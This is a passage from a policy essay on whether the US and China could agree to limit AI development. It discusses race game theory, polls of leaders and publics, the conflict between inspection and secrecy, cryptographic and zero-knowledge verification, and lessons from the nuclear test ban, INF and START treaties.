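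Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War cases. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built up quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Inspectors could have shown the United States that it was ahead. Also in 1957, the launch of Sputnik showed the United States that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and it rushed to put up its own satellite within four months. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race. These examples show that the mechanism is plausible, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to fit the model, and building more missiles is not quite the same as making them carelessly.

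The example agreement could run into this problem, since it sets no cap on training runs. If the two states are nearly level and both think a small lead would be decisive, Washington might use a declaration from Beijing to work out how much faster it has to go. A cap would make the same information less dangerous, because neither state could use it to speed up past the limit without breaking the agreement.

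Information also does more good when states can respond to it over time. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, each team picks one level of safety and the race is over. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can pause, watch and resume. When the companies can hide new capabilities for a while before releasing them, pacing becomes harder to sustain, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. For verification, knowing whether a rival has broken a limit is therefore more useful than knowing exactly how good its models are. (Whether a state can reveal the first without the second is the subject of the next section.)

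### What leaders and publics believe

The Center for American Progress reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This is a prediction about China, and it doesn't show what he would prefer if China did pause. If Bessent meant it literally, he was describing a trust dilemma with a very low *p*, because a leader in a prisoner's dilemma would race even if China paused. He may equally have been giving a convenient reason for a race he wants to win. President Trump has been plainer about wanting to win, declaring that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence."

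Chinese leaders speak more about control. In 2026 Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for early warning and emergency response systems, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI wants a global halt and collected the statements to show that China might cooperate, so the selection is favourable. An essay published by Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, proposes separating "the governance of risks from the competition over capabilities", which would let the race continue. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026) reported in July that China was close behind in models and ahead in AI patents and robotics, and said a country in that position was unlikely to slow down. None of these sources shows whether Xi would prefer joint restraint to a Chinese victory.

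In a survey described by Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace about right and 8 per cent thought it too slow. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from September, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if they slowed development, and 9 per cent opposed them. Thirty per cent wanted American companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down.

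These questions leave out how China would respond. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* polled voters on the trade-off in April 2026, and a majority chose stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead. In the tables' terms, those voters would accept unilateral restraint. Evidently they either do not consider falling behind a disaster or do not believe it would happen.

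Americans give more competitive answers to other survey questions. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that Americans care strongly about staying ahead of China. In a June 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 54 per cent of Republicans called it important for the United States to be the leader in AI, against 34 per cent of Democrats. The America's New Majority Project asked the same people about the pace of AI development before and after they considered the threat of Chinese leadership. The share who wanted AI developed as quickly as possible rose by 14 percentage points to 33 per cent, but 50 per cent still preferred limits. Only 4 per cent placed a great deal of trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply.

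That last answer is about *p*, and the others are mostly about payoffs. A public that wants limits but does not trust China fits a trust dilemma fairly well. But to measure this properly, pollsters would need to ask people to rank all four outcomes, including the one in which both countries hold back and inspectors can check. They would also need to ask officials, who know more about both countries' capabilities and may care more about power.

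The Chinese evidence is much thinner. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University in April 2024. Eighty per cent agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 7.5 per cent disagreed. Optimism about AI is compatible with either game. Students at two elite universities also do not represent the country or the Politburo, although some may one day advise the government.

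Wargames come closer to the decisions that leaders would face. Katzke and Futerman cite one by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, in which players simulate a race to radically transformative AI. States that fell behind regularly went to war with the leader, and the designers thought such states would "likely feel justified" in attacking if no treaty protected their autonomy. This supports the view that winning alone is dangerous and may benefit the winner less than a confident leader assumes. However, players know that nobody will die, and the designers decide how powerful the AI becomes and how well players can see one another, which are two of the main points in dispute.

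### The odds of a lasting lead and of losing control

Which of the two games applies depends mainly on two probabilities: that a lead would prove decisive and lasting, and that a state which races would lose control of what it built. Suppose, using the payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma, that a state racing alone gets 4 if its lead lasts but only 1 if its rival catches up, while joint restraint is worth 3. Even with no danger of losing control, racing alone is better only if the chance of a lasting lead is above two in three.

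If a loss of control counts as −6, a state that is certain its lead would last should prefer joint restraint when it puts the chance of losing control above 10 per cent. If the state is only 80 per cent sure of its lead, this threshold falls to about 4 per cent. Someone who expects a loss of control to end in human extinction might count it as −96, which would lower the threshold to 1 per cent even for a state that is certain of its lead.

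People who disagree about racing often disagree about these inputs. Aschenbrenner expects a lead of months to become overwhelming once AI does the research, while Fearon doubts that any lead in AI would let one nuclear power disarm another. The short gaps between recent American and Chinese models support Fearon, since they suggest that a lead is hard to keep, but they come from a period before AI systems could run research largely by themselves. On loss of control, Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, 38 to 51 per cent of whom saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction or a permanent loss of control. On the numbers above, a leader who took that estimate seriously would want joint restraint. But the survey also implies that about half of the field puts the chance lower, and it did not cover the risk under a careful government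 with a comfortable lead.

The two probabilities are also connected. Katzke and Futerman point out that a lead is most likely to be decisive if capabilities leap ahead within a short time, which is also when developers would have the least time to learn how to control the system. Someone who thinks winning would bring an enormous advantage should therefore worry more about losing control of the system. An advocate of racing could reply that a slower advantage, built up over years through more chips and better factories, might also be decisive. Katzke and Futerman answer that the rival would then see defeat coming and have time to catch up, steal the technology or attack.

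Washington and Beijing might judge the risks and benefits of racing differently. If China feared a loss of control and the United States was confident of a lasting lead, China would be in a trust dilemma and the United States in a prisoner's dilemma. China would restrain itself if it trusted the United States, but it would have good reason to distrust it. Since neither government can see the other's private estimates, negotiators would have to plan for a partner that wants to win, with inspections that catch cheating before the cheater gains much.

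## Can a state prove compliance without exposing its secrets?

Inspectors who get close enough to catch cheating early will also see things their hosts want to hide. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason rivals so seldom agree to limit their weapons. The usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, doesn't account for why states refuse to let foreign inspectors go anywhere at any time, which could prove their honesty.

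### How much a state can afford to show

In their model, one state could build a new weapon, and the other could respond by attacking or by arming too. An agreement would let both states avoid these outcomes, but monitoring must make cheating easy enough to detect that neither would gain from it. Inspectors also must not learn so much about the inspected state that their government would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement.

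The first requirement sets a minimum rate of detection. Suppose that in each period a cheat has a probability *λ* of finishing the weapon. If it has not finished, monitors catch it with probability *τ*. Cheating costs *k* per period. Let *G* be how much better off the cheat is with the weapon than it would be if the agreement collapsed, and *S* the total that both sides gain from the agreement, which the other state can offer as a reward for compliance. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the state complies if

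(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, either because monitors catch the cheat or because a finished weapon reveals it. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. With illustrative values of *S* = 10, *G* = 40, *k* = 1 and *λ* = 0.1, monitors need at least a 22 per cent chance of catching a cheat in each period. If the cheat can work twice as fast, so that *λ* = 0.2, they need about a 63 per cent chance.

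The second requirement sets a maximum level of openness. The inspecting state could attack using what its inspectors have seen, and the inspected state could expel them and start arming. If the two states' payoffs from those options add up to more than the total payoff from peace, no agreement will keep both states in it. Opening more sites makes an attack more attractive, so at some point further openness becomes unsafe. If that point comes at a detection rate of 40 per cent, an agreement is possible with the slower cheat at any rate between 22 and 40 per cent, but impossible with the faster one.

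States can avoid the problem if satellites and spies are good enough to meet the first requirement without inspectors. And if inspections gave away nothing of military value, the model implies that rivals would always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. A state that spots cheating at once is no worse off than it would have been in an open arms race. (The prisoner's dilemma in the previous section gave a gloomier result because the cheat there could gain ground before anyone noticed.)

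This strong claim depends on treating arms as a pure cost. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that their model does not cover limits that sacrifice something of civilian value, such as a ban on all motor vehicles to prevent tanks. A cap on AI training would be such a limit, because the banned models might have earned money or helped cure diseases. The example agreement avoids most of this difficulty because it lets companies train whatever they declare. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that rivals may also fail to agree because one of them does not want a deal.

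### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three sets of negotiations, which they chose for their variety. The arms races involved account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

Iraq had suspended its work on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons by 1996, though it planned to resume once sanctions ended. To confirm this, inspectors needed to search Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were big enough to hide a weapons programme, and question the Special Security Office, which had concealed the earlier programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces and the same office guarded him, while the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. The CIA had already infiltrated inspection teams. In recorded meetings, Saddam and his officials discussed the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials took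 Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it was hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Countries could count each other's battleships without inspectors because the ships took years to build and were hard to hide. Air forces were harder to check because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Allied inspectors had monitored defeated Germany successfully, but Britain would not accept similar visits. The First Lord of the Admiralty feared that inspections would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard" and show France how little Britain's promise to defend it was worth.

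The third set comes from the Cold War. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept them itself. Its later proposal covered only one Soviet production plant, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type without revealing the design of the others. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence. The two sides signed the treaty in 1987.

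Designing better inspections and reassessing which secrets mattered made that agreement possible. Negotiators today can do both. The case also shows a weakness in the evidence, because Coe and Vaynman judge how dangerous inspections were largely from what officials thought or said about them. An official who dislikes an agreement for other reasons can object that it would let in spies.

### Where data centres fall

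In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) identify two properties that make this problem worse for some technologies than others, and assess 24 technologies on both. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and it determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how many other secrets an inspector might see.

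| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell military from civilian** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell** | Nuclear fuel production: states accepted intrusive inspections | Modern drones, cyber weapons, satellites since the 1970s: almost no agreements |

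Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". The only agreement they found there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

A technology's position in the table can change over time. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, and talks on a missile freeze failed. A decade later, the missiles were in hardened silos while the space rockets flew from large, well-known launch centres, so the Americans no longer insisted on inspections. Satellite technology, by contrast, became harder to distinguish from weapons. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators kept asking to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons.

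Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. An inspector would need access to a system's inner workings to tell whether it was military, and AI will probably spread into so many weapons and products that no state would allow that access. They suggest that states restrict what others do with AI instead of what they possess, although a violation would then be discovered only after the harm was done. Their prediction about AI comes from their theory. The 24 technologies in their study are all weapons or weapon platforms, and the study leaves out components and supporting technologies, a category that arguably includes most AI.

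Data centres are easier to observe than software, but nobody can tell from outside whether one is training a model, answering customers' questions or analysing photographs for an intelligence agency. They therefore rank somewhere in the middle for distinguishability. Inspectors have an easier task under the example agreement because they only need to know whether a training run crossed the threshold, not what the model is for.

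Data centres do badly on integration. To check the size of a training run, monitors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. Daley points out that the answers could also show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about a project to build superintelligence, which they think would be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That might be true of a dedicated government site, but it is less true of a company that trains its best models alongside the products it sells.

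A limit on large training runs is therefore more like the old naval limits, under which governments could observe the main facts from a distance but had to restrict closer inspection. A ban on military AI would fall in the dead zone.

### When doubt leads to more demands

Daley claims that the problems of secrecy and doubt make each other worse. Suppose that under the example agreement Beijing fears that American monitors will work out when its next model is due, so it supplies only monthly totals of chip use. Washington cannot rule out a forbidden run hidden in the totals. Senators who oppose the agreement say so and demand hourly records, which would reveal much more about Chinese laboratories. Beijing now has a better reason to refuse.

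*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) makes the general point that tools which help a state check an agreement can also help it gain a military advantage. With AI, the same software that spots a suspicious training run can extract secrets from records that looked harmless. A single yes-or-no answer reveals very little, but daily answers about whether a cluster was training would show how often a laboratory starts a new run. A rival could combine those answers with satellite images, hiring notices and electricity use. It could also keep the data and analyse them again in five years with better software, so a cautious government has to consider what future tools might find.

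Domestic politics can speed up the cycle. In 1963, Moscow offered three inspections a year for a nuclear test ban and Washington wanted seven, and both numbers were political judgements. Opponents of an agreement can also treat any conceivable way of cheating as proof that it can't be verified.

Daley describes a plausible process but does not measure it, and the missile talks of the 1980s are a counterexample, since the Americans asked for less access and got an agreement. His proposals are meant only to slow the cycle. The main one is *filterability*, which means that monitors can separate the evidence of compliance from everything else. He thinks the inspected state must be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, and not just rely on their promise to ignore what they should not see.

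To meet this requirement, a technical body would have to state what each instrument can reveal beyond the agreed claim, then test how much more a rival could learn by asking the same question many times or combining the answers with other data. Daley cites recent experiments on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced such leaks in six narrowly defined verification tasks. He cautions that success on these tasks does not show that a whole monitoring system would hold up against a hostile state. No filter limits what intelligence agencies learn by other means.

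### How to check a warhead without seeing it

Nuclear scientists have spent decades on a version of this problem. When a state promises to dismantle warheads, inspectors want to confirm that the objects it takes apart are real, but the state cannot let them look inside because the design is secret. Inspectors could check for a few general attributes, but *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) warns that the list of attributes may itself be sensitive. Under many proposals, inspectors would therefore compare each object with a *template*, a warhead that both sides already accept as genuine.

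An *information barrier* is one way to make the comparison. An instrument measures the radiation from the object, a computer inside a sealed box compares the reading with the template, and the inspectors see only a pass or a fail. But the secret data are still in the box. The host may worry that the inspectors have hidden a transmitter in it, and the inspectors may worry that the host has rigged it to pass every object.

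In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that never records the secret. They adapted the *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic technique for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *ZKPs* (2020) describes the method with photographic film. The host secretly exposes two films so that each carries the negative of the template's X-ray-like image, then seals each film in a box. One box goes behind the template and the other behind the object that the host wants to prove genuine. A beam passes through both objects onto the films. A genuine warhead's image cancels out the negative and leaves an even grey, while an object that differs from the template leaves a visible shape.

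A dishonest host could bring a dummy and prepare one film to match it. To prevent this, the inspectors choose at random which film goes behind which object. Half the time the doctored film ends up behind the template and the trick fails. A cheat has a 1 in 32 chance of getting through five rounds, and less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through ten. An honest host reveals nothing, because the inspectors already know they will see two grey films every time.

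In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues showed that the idea works in a laboratory. They used a beam of neutrons and detectors containing tiny droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them. The detectors have no electronics for either side to tamper with. The experiment showed whether two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition.

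Researchers later looked for more practical instruments. In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019), the host puts a filter of secret composition in the neutron beam, so inspectors measure the warhead and filter together. They can calculate an upper limit on the warhead's contents, but a filter with one or two kilograms of plutonium makes that limit too high to be useful. The researchers do not call this zero-knowledge because it protects most of the useful information but perhaps not all of it. To build trust in the equipment, they suggest that the inspectors supply several copies and the hosts take apart all but two.

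*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) reports a complete measuring system with no software or programmable parts, which leaves fewer places to hide a means of cheating. It also mentions related work at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, so Chinese scientists are studying the problem too.

None of these instruments can show that the template is genuine. If the host supplies a fake template, every later match is between two fakes. The 2017 study leaves this question open because the answer depends on classified knowledge of how a country has handled its stockpile.

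### Proving facts about a computation

Cryptographers invented zero-knowledge proofs for computations, so in one respect the proofs suit AI better than they suit warheads. Lawfare explains how they might serve a treaty between the United States and China. One side runs agreed code on its private data. It then shows the other side the result and evidence that it used the right code and data, without revealing the data.

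A related tool, the *cryptographic commitment*, lets someone commit to the contents of a record without revealing them. Under the example agreement, a Chinese company could deposit a short digital fingerprint of its training code and data before a run. The Americans could learn nothing from the fingerprint alone. If a dispute arose, the company could open an agreed part of the record, and the Americans could check that it had not changed since the deposit. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) discusses the same tool for warhead declarations, where a state could commit to a full list and reveal it in stages.

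A proof that covers every step of a large model's work takes a lot of computing. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reduces the work by using spot checks. A developer commits to a record of all the intermediate steps by which a model produced an answer. The verifier then picks random paths from the answer back to the input, and the developer reveals only the entries along them. This cuts the time to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds. A single check may miss a false claim, but if each check has a 5 per cent chance of catching it, 60 checks will catch it about 95 per cent of the time.

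However, the opened entries reveal part of the model. The researchers suggest adding a zero-knowledge proof for the few entries on each path, which they expect to be faster than proving the whole computation that way. Their method also applies to a finished model producing answers, while the example agreement is about training.

The number of operations in a run is a matter of arithmetic, but whether a model is too dangerous to release is harder to prove because it may depend on expert judgement. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) examines computations that rely on an outside source of answers, which theorists call an oracle. The aim is to let a verifier check the result with far less work than the original computation, and without seeing confidential data. Earlier research found limits on such shortcuts even when nothing has to stay secret.

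*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that both countries might one day trust an AI system to examine a model and report only the agreed finding. Such a system could answer questions too complicated for a simple proof, but this depends on favourable progress in the technology. As with the sealed box, each government would also have to satisfy itself that the other had not tampered with the system.

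### What an outside evaluator could pass on

Evidence about frontier AI could be hard to share even when no hostile government is involved. Suppose an American AI company lets an independent evaluator study its internal data to estimate how fast its models are improving. The evaluator publishes the estimate, but the company redacts most of the supporting evidence because the details could help competitors speed up.

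Readers would then get the conclusion without the evidence, much as an inspector using an information barrier sees only a pass or a fail. Readers who trusted the evaluator would learn something important, but the rest would have no way to check the reasoning. Officials in Beijing would have little reason to rely on an evaluator that an American company had invited in. The company would face a commercial version of Coe and Vaynman's problem if the evidence most persuasive to an outsider was also the most useful to a competitor.

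Inspections under a treaty would differ in several ways. A company can share secrets with an evaluator that builds no models of its own, but it would never share them with a competitor, let alone a Chinese laboratory. A Chinese government inspector who saw the unredacted evidence would learn what the redactions were meant to protect. The pace of research is also a broad question, and it is hard to answer without looking at how the research works. An inspector who had to confirm only the size of a training run could do so with much less information. And the company in this example volunteers, whereas a treaty would oblige companies to cooperate even when they had something to hide.

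A neutral organisation could in principle act as the evaluator for two governments. Coe and Vaynman think this would remove the conflict between transparency and security if both sides trusted the organisation to report cheating and keep everything else secret. Iraq had reason to doubt that an organisation would keep its secrets. Bilateral agreements have rarely used one. *Who Watches?*, a comparison of past agreements, counts 61 verification mechanisms in bilateral agreements, 58 of which used the parties' own inspectors. If Washington and Beijing followed that pattern, Chinese officials would check American data centres and American officials would check Chinese ones. Redacting a report after such a visit would not protect what the inspectors had already seen, so the instruments would have to keep secrets hidden from them during the inspection.

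## What nuclear test bans and missile treaties show

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a treaty to ban all nuclear tests, but they disagreed over inspections. Moscow offered to let foreign inspectors visit the sites of three suspicious tremors a year, and Washington wanted seven. The treaty they signed that August did not cover underground tests. Yet 25 years later each government had inspectors living near one of the other's missile plants, and by 2011 American and Russian officers were counting the warheads on each other's missiles.

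### Three inspections or seven

Both sides had changed their numbers before. In 1960, the Soviet Union proposed three inspections a year and the United States proposed 20, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. Moscow withdrew its offer in November 1961, complaining that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

It renewed the offer partly because of a misunderstanding. The American negotiator Arthur Dean had spoken informally twice with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. Dean remembered suggesting eight to ten inspections a year, but the Soviets thought he had said two to four. In December 1962 Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy to accept this "offer", and Kennedy had to tell him that there had been no such offer. *Summary of Print Volume VII*, from the State Department's Office of the Historian, describes the misunderstanding and says Soviet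 negotiators kept citing the lower figure for months.

When the final talks opened in Moscow in July 1963, Khrushchev refused any inspections. The negotiators turned to an American and British draft from the previous summer, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Each side could detect such tests from outside the other's territory. As the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains, leaving out underground tests removed the need for the inspections that worried the Kremlin, and the negotiators finished within two weeks.

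The two governments also disagreed about what inspection was for, according to Allan Krass's 1985 study for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Washington thought a promise to disarm was empty without some way to check whether the other side kept it, while Moscow regarded inspection without disarmament as espionage.

### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

An underground explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards in every direction, while an earthquake happens when two masses of rock slip past each other. As a result, if an explosion and an earthquake send equally strong waves through the Earth's interior, the explosion's surface waves are weaker. Many earthquakes also start deeper than anyone can drill. Seismologists can usually tell the two apart when many stations record a strong signal.

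Small tremors are harder to identify because background noise hides their surface waves. They are also more common, with roughly ten times as many for each step down the magnitude scale. A government that wanted to detect smaller tests therefore had to deal with many more ambiguous events, and inspections could settle some of them.

In 1962 Soviet and American scientists suggested placing automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", on each other's territory. Khrushchev liked the idea. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, replied that the boxes could not replace inspections because so little was known about earthquakes in the Soviet Union. Kennedy told Khrushchev that two or three stations would be far too few.

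A tester might also muffle the explosion by setting it off in a cavity, which seismologists call *decoupling*. A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes it and sends out strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, the pressure spreads over the walls, the rock gives slightly and springs back, and much less energy escapes as waves. American scientists tried this in 1966 in a cavity that an earlier nuclear explosion had left in a Mississippi salt dome. The signal was about 70 times weaker than expected from a bomb packed into solid salt. At that ratio, a 5-kiloton test would look like one of about 70 tons.

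The trick could work, but it would be hard to use for a larger weapon. The tester would need suitable rock, a huge chamber, somewhere to put the excavated rock and a way to keep radioactive gas from leaking. Opponents of a comprehensive ban assumed that the Soviet Union could do all of this, as Daley recounts, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the consequences of being caught.

### Who decides what is adequate

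Drawing on this history, the political scientist Nancy Gallagher argues in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (Gallagher, 1990) that people decide how much risk to tolerate partly according to whether they want the treaty. She rejects the idea that governments first measure what their instruments can detect and then work out whether a treaty is verifiable.

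Gallagher finds that governments agree on verification when the main players at home and abroad want an accord and think that checking it will not be too burdensome. They fail to agree because verification between adversaries creates its own temptations to cheat and spy, and because people who do not want limits deliberately make those problems worse. Her study ends with the Reagan administration announcing that a comprehensive test ban was not an American priority, even if it could be satisfactorily verified.

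This should make anyone wary of officials who call a commitment "unverifiable" or easy to check. But the science still mattered, because as seismology improved, opponents of a test ban had to cite less and less plausible ways of cheating. Some of the people who improved it started decades before governments were ready to use their work.

### Rehearsing for a treaty nobody had agreed

In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, which brought together seismologists from both Cold War blocs and from neutral countries. It worked on how states could pool their earthquake records and left the question of a ban to diplomats. The group ran worldwide trials in 1984 and 1991 and began a third in 1995. In the 1984 trial, countries mainly exchanged measurements their own analysts had taken from seismic recordings. In 1991 they exchanged many more of the recordings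 themselves, and by the third trial, stations were sending data continuously to a prototype centre in Virginia.

Governments negotiated a comprehensive test ban between 1994 and 1996, helped by a monitoring network design that scientists had already tried out. Daley takes this as evidence that joint technical work can come before political agreement. He also notes that the scientists took two decades and worked within established arms control institutions, and he doubts that AI negotiators could wait so long.

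The two superpowers also needed to settle a narrower dispute about measurement. A treaty they signed in 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and some American officials suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. Seismologists estimated the size of a test from the strength of its seismic waves, but rock near the main Soviet test site carried those waves better than rock in Nevada. A formula based on Nevada tests would therefore overestimate the size of tests at the Soviet site.

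In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each side measured one of the other's explosions at close range. The Americans lowered a cable into a hole near the Soviet bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortened gave scientists an independent estimate of the explosion's size to compare with the seismic one. The two governments signed new verification rules in 1990, and the 1974 treaty entered into force that December.

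Amodo, the AI verification firm, names this experiment as a model for its field. The firm also cites Project Vela, the Pentagon programme that paid for much of the American research on detecting tests, including the test in the Mississippi cavity. The joint experiment is the closer precedent for work between rivals because it gave both sides a shared measurement to argue from.

### The network and North Korea

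The 1996 treaty's network uses four kinds of sensor. Seismic stations monitor for underground explosions, underwater microphones for explosions at sea, and low-frequency sound detectors for those in the air. The fourth kind samples the air for radioactive particles and gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear. The full design has 321 stations and 16 laboratories, and an international centre in Vienna passes the data to member states.

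North Korea conducted its first test in October 2006, when the monitoring network was only partly built. The explosion was smaller than a kiloton, but more than 20 of the seismic stations recorded it. About two weeks later, a station in Yellowknife, Canada, picked up traces of radioactive xenon, a gas that can leak from underground tests. The 2009 test was larger, yet no station found xenon from it. After the 2013 test, a detector in Japan picked up the gas 55 days later. The seismic stations recorded all six North Korean tests, the largest of them in September 2017.

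So the network is very good at finding explosions of this size, but proving that one was nuclear depends on radioactive material leaking out and wind carrying it to a detector. North Korea also announced its tests and made no serious effort to muffle them. A state that tested a much smaller bomb in a suitable salt cavity would be harder to catch.

Inspectors could look for evidence that the stations miss, but only once the treaty is in force. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes former negotiators, notes that it still is not. Neither the United States nor China has ratified it. States thus have a working monitoring system for a ban that does not yet legally bind them. In 1963 they did nearly the reverse, adopting a ban that left out whatever they could not monitor.

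### Counting from orbit

Each side relied entirely on satellites to check that the other was obeying the first limits on long-range missiles. A missile silo is a deep concrete shaft with a heavy lid, a fence and a road, and a satellite can photograph the crews digging it. Under the SALT I agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union stopped building new silos and other fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, signed at the same time, limited each side to two missile defence sites, later cut to one, with up to 100 interceptors per site. Both sides promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them, and they set up a commission to discuss complaints.

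Satellite images could show silos, but not how many warheads each missile carried. SALT I did not limit warheads, and both sides went on fitting several to each missile. In 1979, the SALT II negotiators adopted a rule that once a state had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. The United States could check Soviet missiles against this rule because it tracked Soviet missile tests closely.

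SALT II capped each side at 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, a limit that was due to fall to 2,250. The US Senate never approved the treaty, largely because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. According to Mayhew and colleagues, each government still agreed to keep to the terms as long as the other did, and this informal arrangement lasted until the mid-1980s.

### At the factory gate

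The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846, while each country's inspectors watched the other's missiles being destroyed. The Soviets blew up many of theirs, and the Americans fired rocket motors in fixed stands until they burned out.

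Inspectors under the INF Treaty first visited the declared sites to check the initial missile count. They watched the missiles' destruction and returned to confirm that sites had closed. Each side could also make short-notice visits to places that had once held the missiles, up to 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) counted 749 American inspections and 554 by the other side through June 1994, including those at the factory gates.

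The hardest problem was at Votkinsk, a closed city near the Urals, where the Soviet Union had assembled the banned SS-20. It wanted to keep using the site to assemble the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles' first stages looked alike, as did their canisters and railcars. But the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and the SS-25's second stage was 20 centimetres longer.

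The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes the solution, which let up to 30 Americans watch the plant's gate day and night for as long as 13 years but not go inside. They could weigh and measure any railcar large enough to hold a banned missile, and use an imaging device to measure the length and diameter of the missile inside. Eight times a year they could pick a missile and look into its open canister. Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II.

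The inspectors led dull lives. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who joined the Americans in 1991, described 30 people confined to about two and a half acres, working 12-hour shifts and asking a day in advance for permission to leave. The two governments also didn't settle many of the working procedures until December 1989, well over a year after the inspectors arrived.

In March 1990 the arrangement nearly broke down. Soviet officials objected to the handling and safety of the American X-ray machine and sent three missiles out of the plant without letting the inspectors scan them. The inspectors took photographs and looked inside one canister. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both capitals then spent five days at the plant and changed the procedures, meeting the Soviet concerns without weakening the machine. Scanning had begun by the end of the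 month.

### A list, then a sample

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1991, limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers, with 6,000 warheads. Every six months the parties exchanged a complete list of what they had and where it was, and they reported changes in between. Inspectors could visit a base at short notice to check it against the list. In the first seven years, according to the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance*, the United States made 335 inspections and Russia 243.

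START I still relied on assigned numbers of warheads, which could badly inflate the total. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* reports that the official count of deployed U.S. warheads in July 2009 was more than 5,900, when the real figure was below 2,200.

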